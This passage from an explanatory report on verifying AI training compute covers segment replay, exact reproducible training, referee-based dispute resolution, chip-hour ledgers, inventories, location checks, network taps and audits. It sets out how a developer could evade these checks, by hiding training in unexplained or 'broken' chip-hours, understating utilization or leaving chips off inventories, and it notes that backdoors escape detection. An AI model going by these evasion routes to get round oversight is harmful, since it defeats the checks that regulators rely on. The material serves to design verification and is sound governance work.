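Repeating the segment can reveal data that the developer secretly added, which the memory test can't find because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. In the experiments, repeating segments exposed those with 50% more text of the same kind, or with just 5% of added computer code.

These results come from a model with 124 million parameters. The memory effect also appeared in published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in the larger models, though it weakened towards the end of training. Both findings are encouraging, but frontier training runs are far larger.

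The method's designers acknowledge that it can miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. It also can't find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because a developer can create one with very little data. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model writes its own training data during the run and no seed can fix the order of that data in advance. For a model like Astra, that could leave a significant part of the training without this protection.

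The verifier also needs to see the data, weights and code. Few customers would show these to a cloud company, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to show them to SpaceXAI. Choi and colleagues suggest re-running the segments on a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connections. The customer could bring the files for the chosen segments there, and the verifier would leave with only the result.

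### Making the arithmetic repeat exactly

If honest training always gives identical results, verifiers don't have to allow for small differences that a forger could exploit. Gensyn, which develops tools for distributed machine learning, has built a library called RepOps that performs additions in the same order on every type of chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports a slowdown of about 60% from using RepOps to train a model with about 1 billion parameters on one A100.

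Gensyn then used RepOps for a complete pre-training run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for 29.5 days. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get exactly the same bits. One machine couldn't repeat the whole run, so they want many volunteers to check different steps.

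To make this possible, they had to control far more than addition. Different chips handle tiny numbers differently and generate different random numbers from the same seed. The order of the data normally changes with the number of accelerators, so they defined one fixed sequence that any cluster can use.

The reproducible training was much slower than an ordinary version of the same training, which ran 5.2 times as fast on six servers and 6.8 times as fast on one. The gap was probably smaller on six because the cluster's slow network held back the ordinary version more. At five times the duration, the hypothetical 68-day run would take 340 days. The team trained in 8-bit arithmetic because reproducible 16-bit training was even slower, but this gave a noticeably higher loss than ordinary 16-bit training.

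Exact gradient exchanges would also be slower on a large cluster. Gensyn's method sends all the gradients in each of several rounds, rather than passing pieces around a ring, and the number of rounds grows with the number of copies of the model. With 128 copies and 6.25 gigabytes of gradients, each accelerator would send about 44 gigabytes instead of 12.4. At 400 Gb/s, that would take 0.9 seconds instead of 0.25.

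*Hawkeye* (2026) describes an approach that doesn't slow the customer at all. A verifier who knows which GPU the customer used can reproduce the exact rounding of Nvidia's matrix units on an ordinary processor. Developers would accept this much more readily, but it covers only matrix multiplication. The verifier still has to reproduce all the other operations, as well as the order in which thousands of accelerators combined their gradients.

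Cryptography can instead provide a short mathematical proof that a computation was correct. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself. Proving a single training step of a 125-million-parameter model takes about 15 minutes.

### Settling a dispute without repeating the run

If two parties get different results, somebody has to decide who is right. Verde, the system that Arun and colleagues designed, lets a referee with very little computing power do so. Suppose two providers both claim to have completed the same 1.25 million training steps, but their final weights differ:

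1. Each sends the referee the hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 12,500 steps.
2. The providers repeat those steps and send 100 new hashes, which narrows it to 125 steps. One or two more rounds identify the first step on which they disagree.
3. For that step, both send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs.
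4. The referee performs that one operation and rejects the provider whose output is wrong.

The providers have to repeat only about 1% of the run to settle the dispute. The method needs exact arithmetic, since otherwise two honest providers would disagree at the first step. It also needs at least one provider to be honest. If both lie, the referee can reject one and accept the other's false result.

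Paying two providers for a whole frontier run would double its cost, so few customers would use Verde that way. Verde is better suited to sampling. If a verifier repeats 300 segments and the customer disputes the outcome of one, a neutral referee could settle the dispute by checking a single operation, and would see only a tiny part of the customer's data and weights.

### What an honest transcript leaves out

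Even if every segment matches exactly, the customer may still have trained a second model on other chips, or on the same chips before or after the declared run. An accurate transcript of the declared run would not show this.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared uses of compute. To check declared uses, a verifier confirms that the customer produced its models as it claimed and that the models have the required properties. Re-running samples of the work helps with this. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier has to make sure that there are no hidden data centers and account for all the work in the known ones, by showing that the declared workloads add up to everything a stated set of chips could have done.

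### A ledger for 4,096 chips

Full accounting requires an inventory of the chips, a record of what each chip did at every hour, and a comparison of the total with the cluster's capacity. A cluster of 4,096 H100s has 4,096 × 90 × 24 = 8,847,360 chip-hours in 90 days. Its ledger might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 7,608,730 | 86% | Transcript and repeated segments |
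| Work repeated after failures | 265,421 | 3% | Checkpoints and error logs |
| Saving and restarting | 353,894 | 4% | Storage records |
| Repairs and spare servers | 265,421 | 3% | Repair records and power readings |
| Tests and small experiments | 176,947 | 2% | Shorter transcripts |
| Unexplained | 176,947 | 2% | None |

The unexplained time equals 82 chips working for the whole 90 days. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the compute used to train Covenant-72B and a fortieth of the European Union's threshold. A verifier could accept that for most purposes. But on 100,000 H100s, the same 2% would be 2,000 chips and 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the compute of the DeepSeek-V3 run. The acceptable gap should therefore be set as an amount of compute rather than a percentage.

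A customer could also hide work in the explained entries. A server listed as broken could be training something, which is why power readings are useful even though they measure compute badly. The customer could also understate how fast its chips are. If the declared run reached 40% utilization but the customer claimed 35%, the run needed only seven eighths of the chip-hours listed for it in the ledger. That leaves about 950,000 chip-hours free for other work, more than five times the unexplained amount.

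Repeating samples can close much of this gap if the verifier uses the same kind of machines and measures how long each segment takes. If a segment takes ten minutes in the ledger but less than nine when repeated, the customer needs to account for the extra time. Without such tests, the verifier would have to estimate the best speed that the cluster could have reached, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

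Shavit's chip logs would provide another check. If a secret run used 2% of all chip time, a snapshot of a random chip at a random moment would have a 2% chance of containing the run's weights. About 150 such snapshots would have a 95% chance of including at least one with those weights, and the developer would have no training transcript to explain it.

The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests filling the chips' spare time instead. Chips would have to spend it solving puzzles whose answers are easy to check, or keep their memory full, so that more than 95% of the computation was accounted for. That would leave developers at most 5% for secretly generating reinforcement-learning answers. The author guesses that this alone would make training with current algorithms infeasible. The plan would also waste a lot of electricity.

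### Who says there are only 4,096 chips?

Even a perfect ledger can't account for every chip if the provider left some off its inventory. The provider may have made a mistake in the inventory, such as counting servers it returned months ago, or it may be helping the customer. The inventory therefore needs evidence from sources the provider doesn't control.

Sales records are the natural place to start, because few companies make advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. If the makers' records show that a provider bought 4,300 H100s and it declares 4,096, the 204 missing chips matter more than the 2% gap in the ledger. The provider may have resold them or may still have them in storage, but the verifier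 knows to ask where they are. Shavit's directory of chip owners would also record each later sale, which would make this comparison routine.

Location checks can show whether a chip is still at its recorded location. A nearby trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the reply came from at most 200 kilometres away, given the speed of light in optical fiber. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Someone who extracts the signing key could answer from a different machine, though, so the check depends on the same physical protection as attestation.

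Inspectors can visit the site and compare serial numbers with the inventory. If 2% of the listed chips were missing, checking about 150 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. However, inspecting a known building won't reveal an undeclared one. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, but small sites would be much harder to detect.

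Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices vetted by both sides that would sit inside the data center and intercept the data passing between chips. The verifier could check the list by looking for traffic that doesn't fit the declared work, such as 82 supposedly idle chips exchanging gradients. The taps could be added to existing clusters, but they would also intercept some of the customer's most valuable secrets, so they would need strict limits on what data leaves the device.

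An outside auditor could combine this evidence if the auditor chooses which records and racks to examine. If the provider makes the selection and supplies all the records, an audit does little to uncover deliberate deception. A secret run on thousands of chips would involve engineers, technicians and managers, who may know what the records leave out. Baker and colleagues propose reaching them through confidential interviews and whistleblower programs. How well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

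### Which checks exist today

Most of these checks are still proposals, and the working ones have been tried only on a small scale:

| Check | How far it has come | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating segments within a tolerance | Experiments on small language models | A frontier-scale test and a version for reinforcement learning |
| Exact replay | One complete run of a 1.6-billion-parameter model | Much greater speed and checks by outsiders |
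| Weight fingerprints logged by chips | Proposed | Firmware from the chipmakers |
| Full accounting | Proposed | A reliable way to tell how much the chips could have done |
| Sales records | Sellers have them, and the US rule requires some monthly reports | A register that includes resales |
| Location checks | Nvidia plans to require its tracking technology from some providers abroad | Protection against stolen keys |
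| Network taps | Proposed | Suitable devices and a way to analyse the traffic |
| Inspections and outside audits | Familiar from nuclear agreements, and possible under some cloud contracts | Rights of access and trusted clusters |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Possible with little preparation | Evidence that they work against a determined state |

Governments have made more progress on collecting declarations than on checking them. The US executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required providers to report clusters that had fast enough networks and were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak). Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

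Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build six largely separate layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. They expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Their summary ranks the layers by readiness, with those that rely on people first, but gives no dates.

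The estimate Ansari quotes, a total of five and a half to eight years, applies only to new on-chip mechanisms. Taps and sensors could be ready sooner because they can be fitted to existing clusters. Re-running segments doesn't need new chips, but the customer has to start saving its transcript before the run begins.
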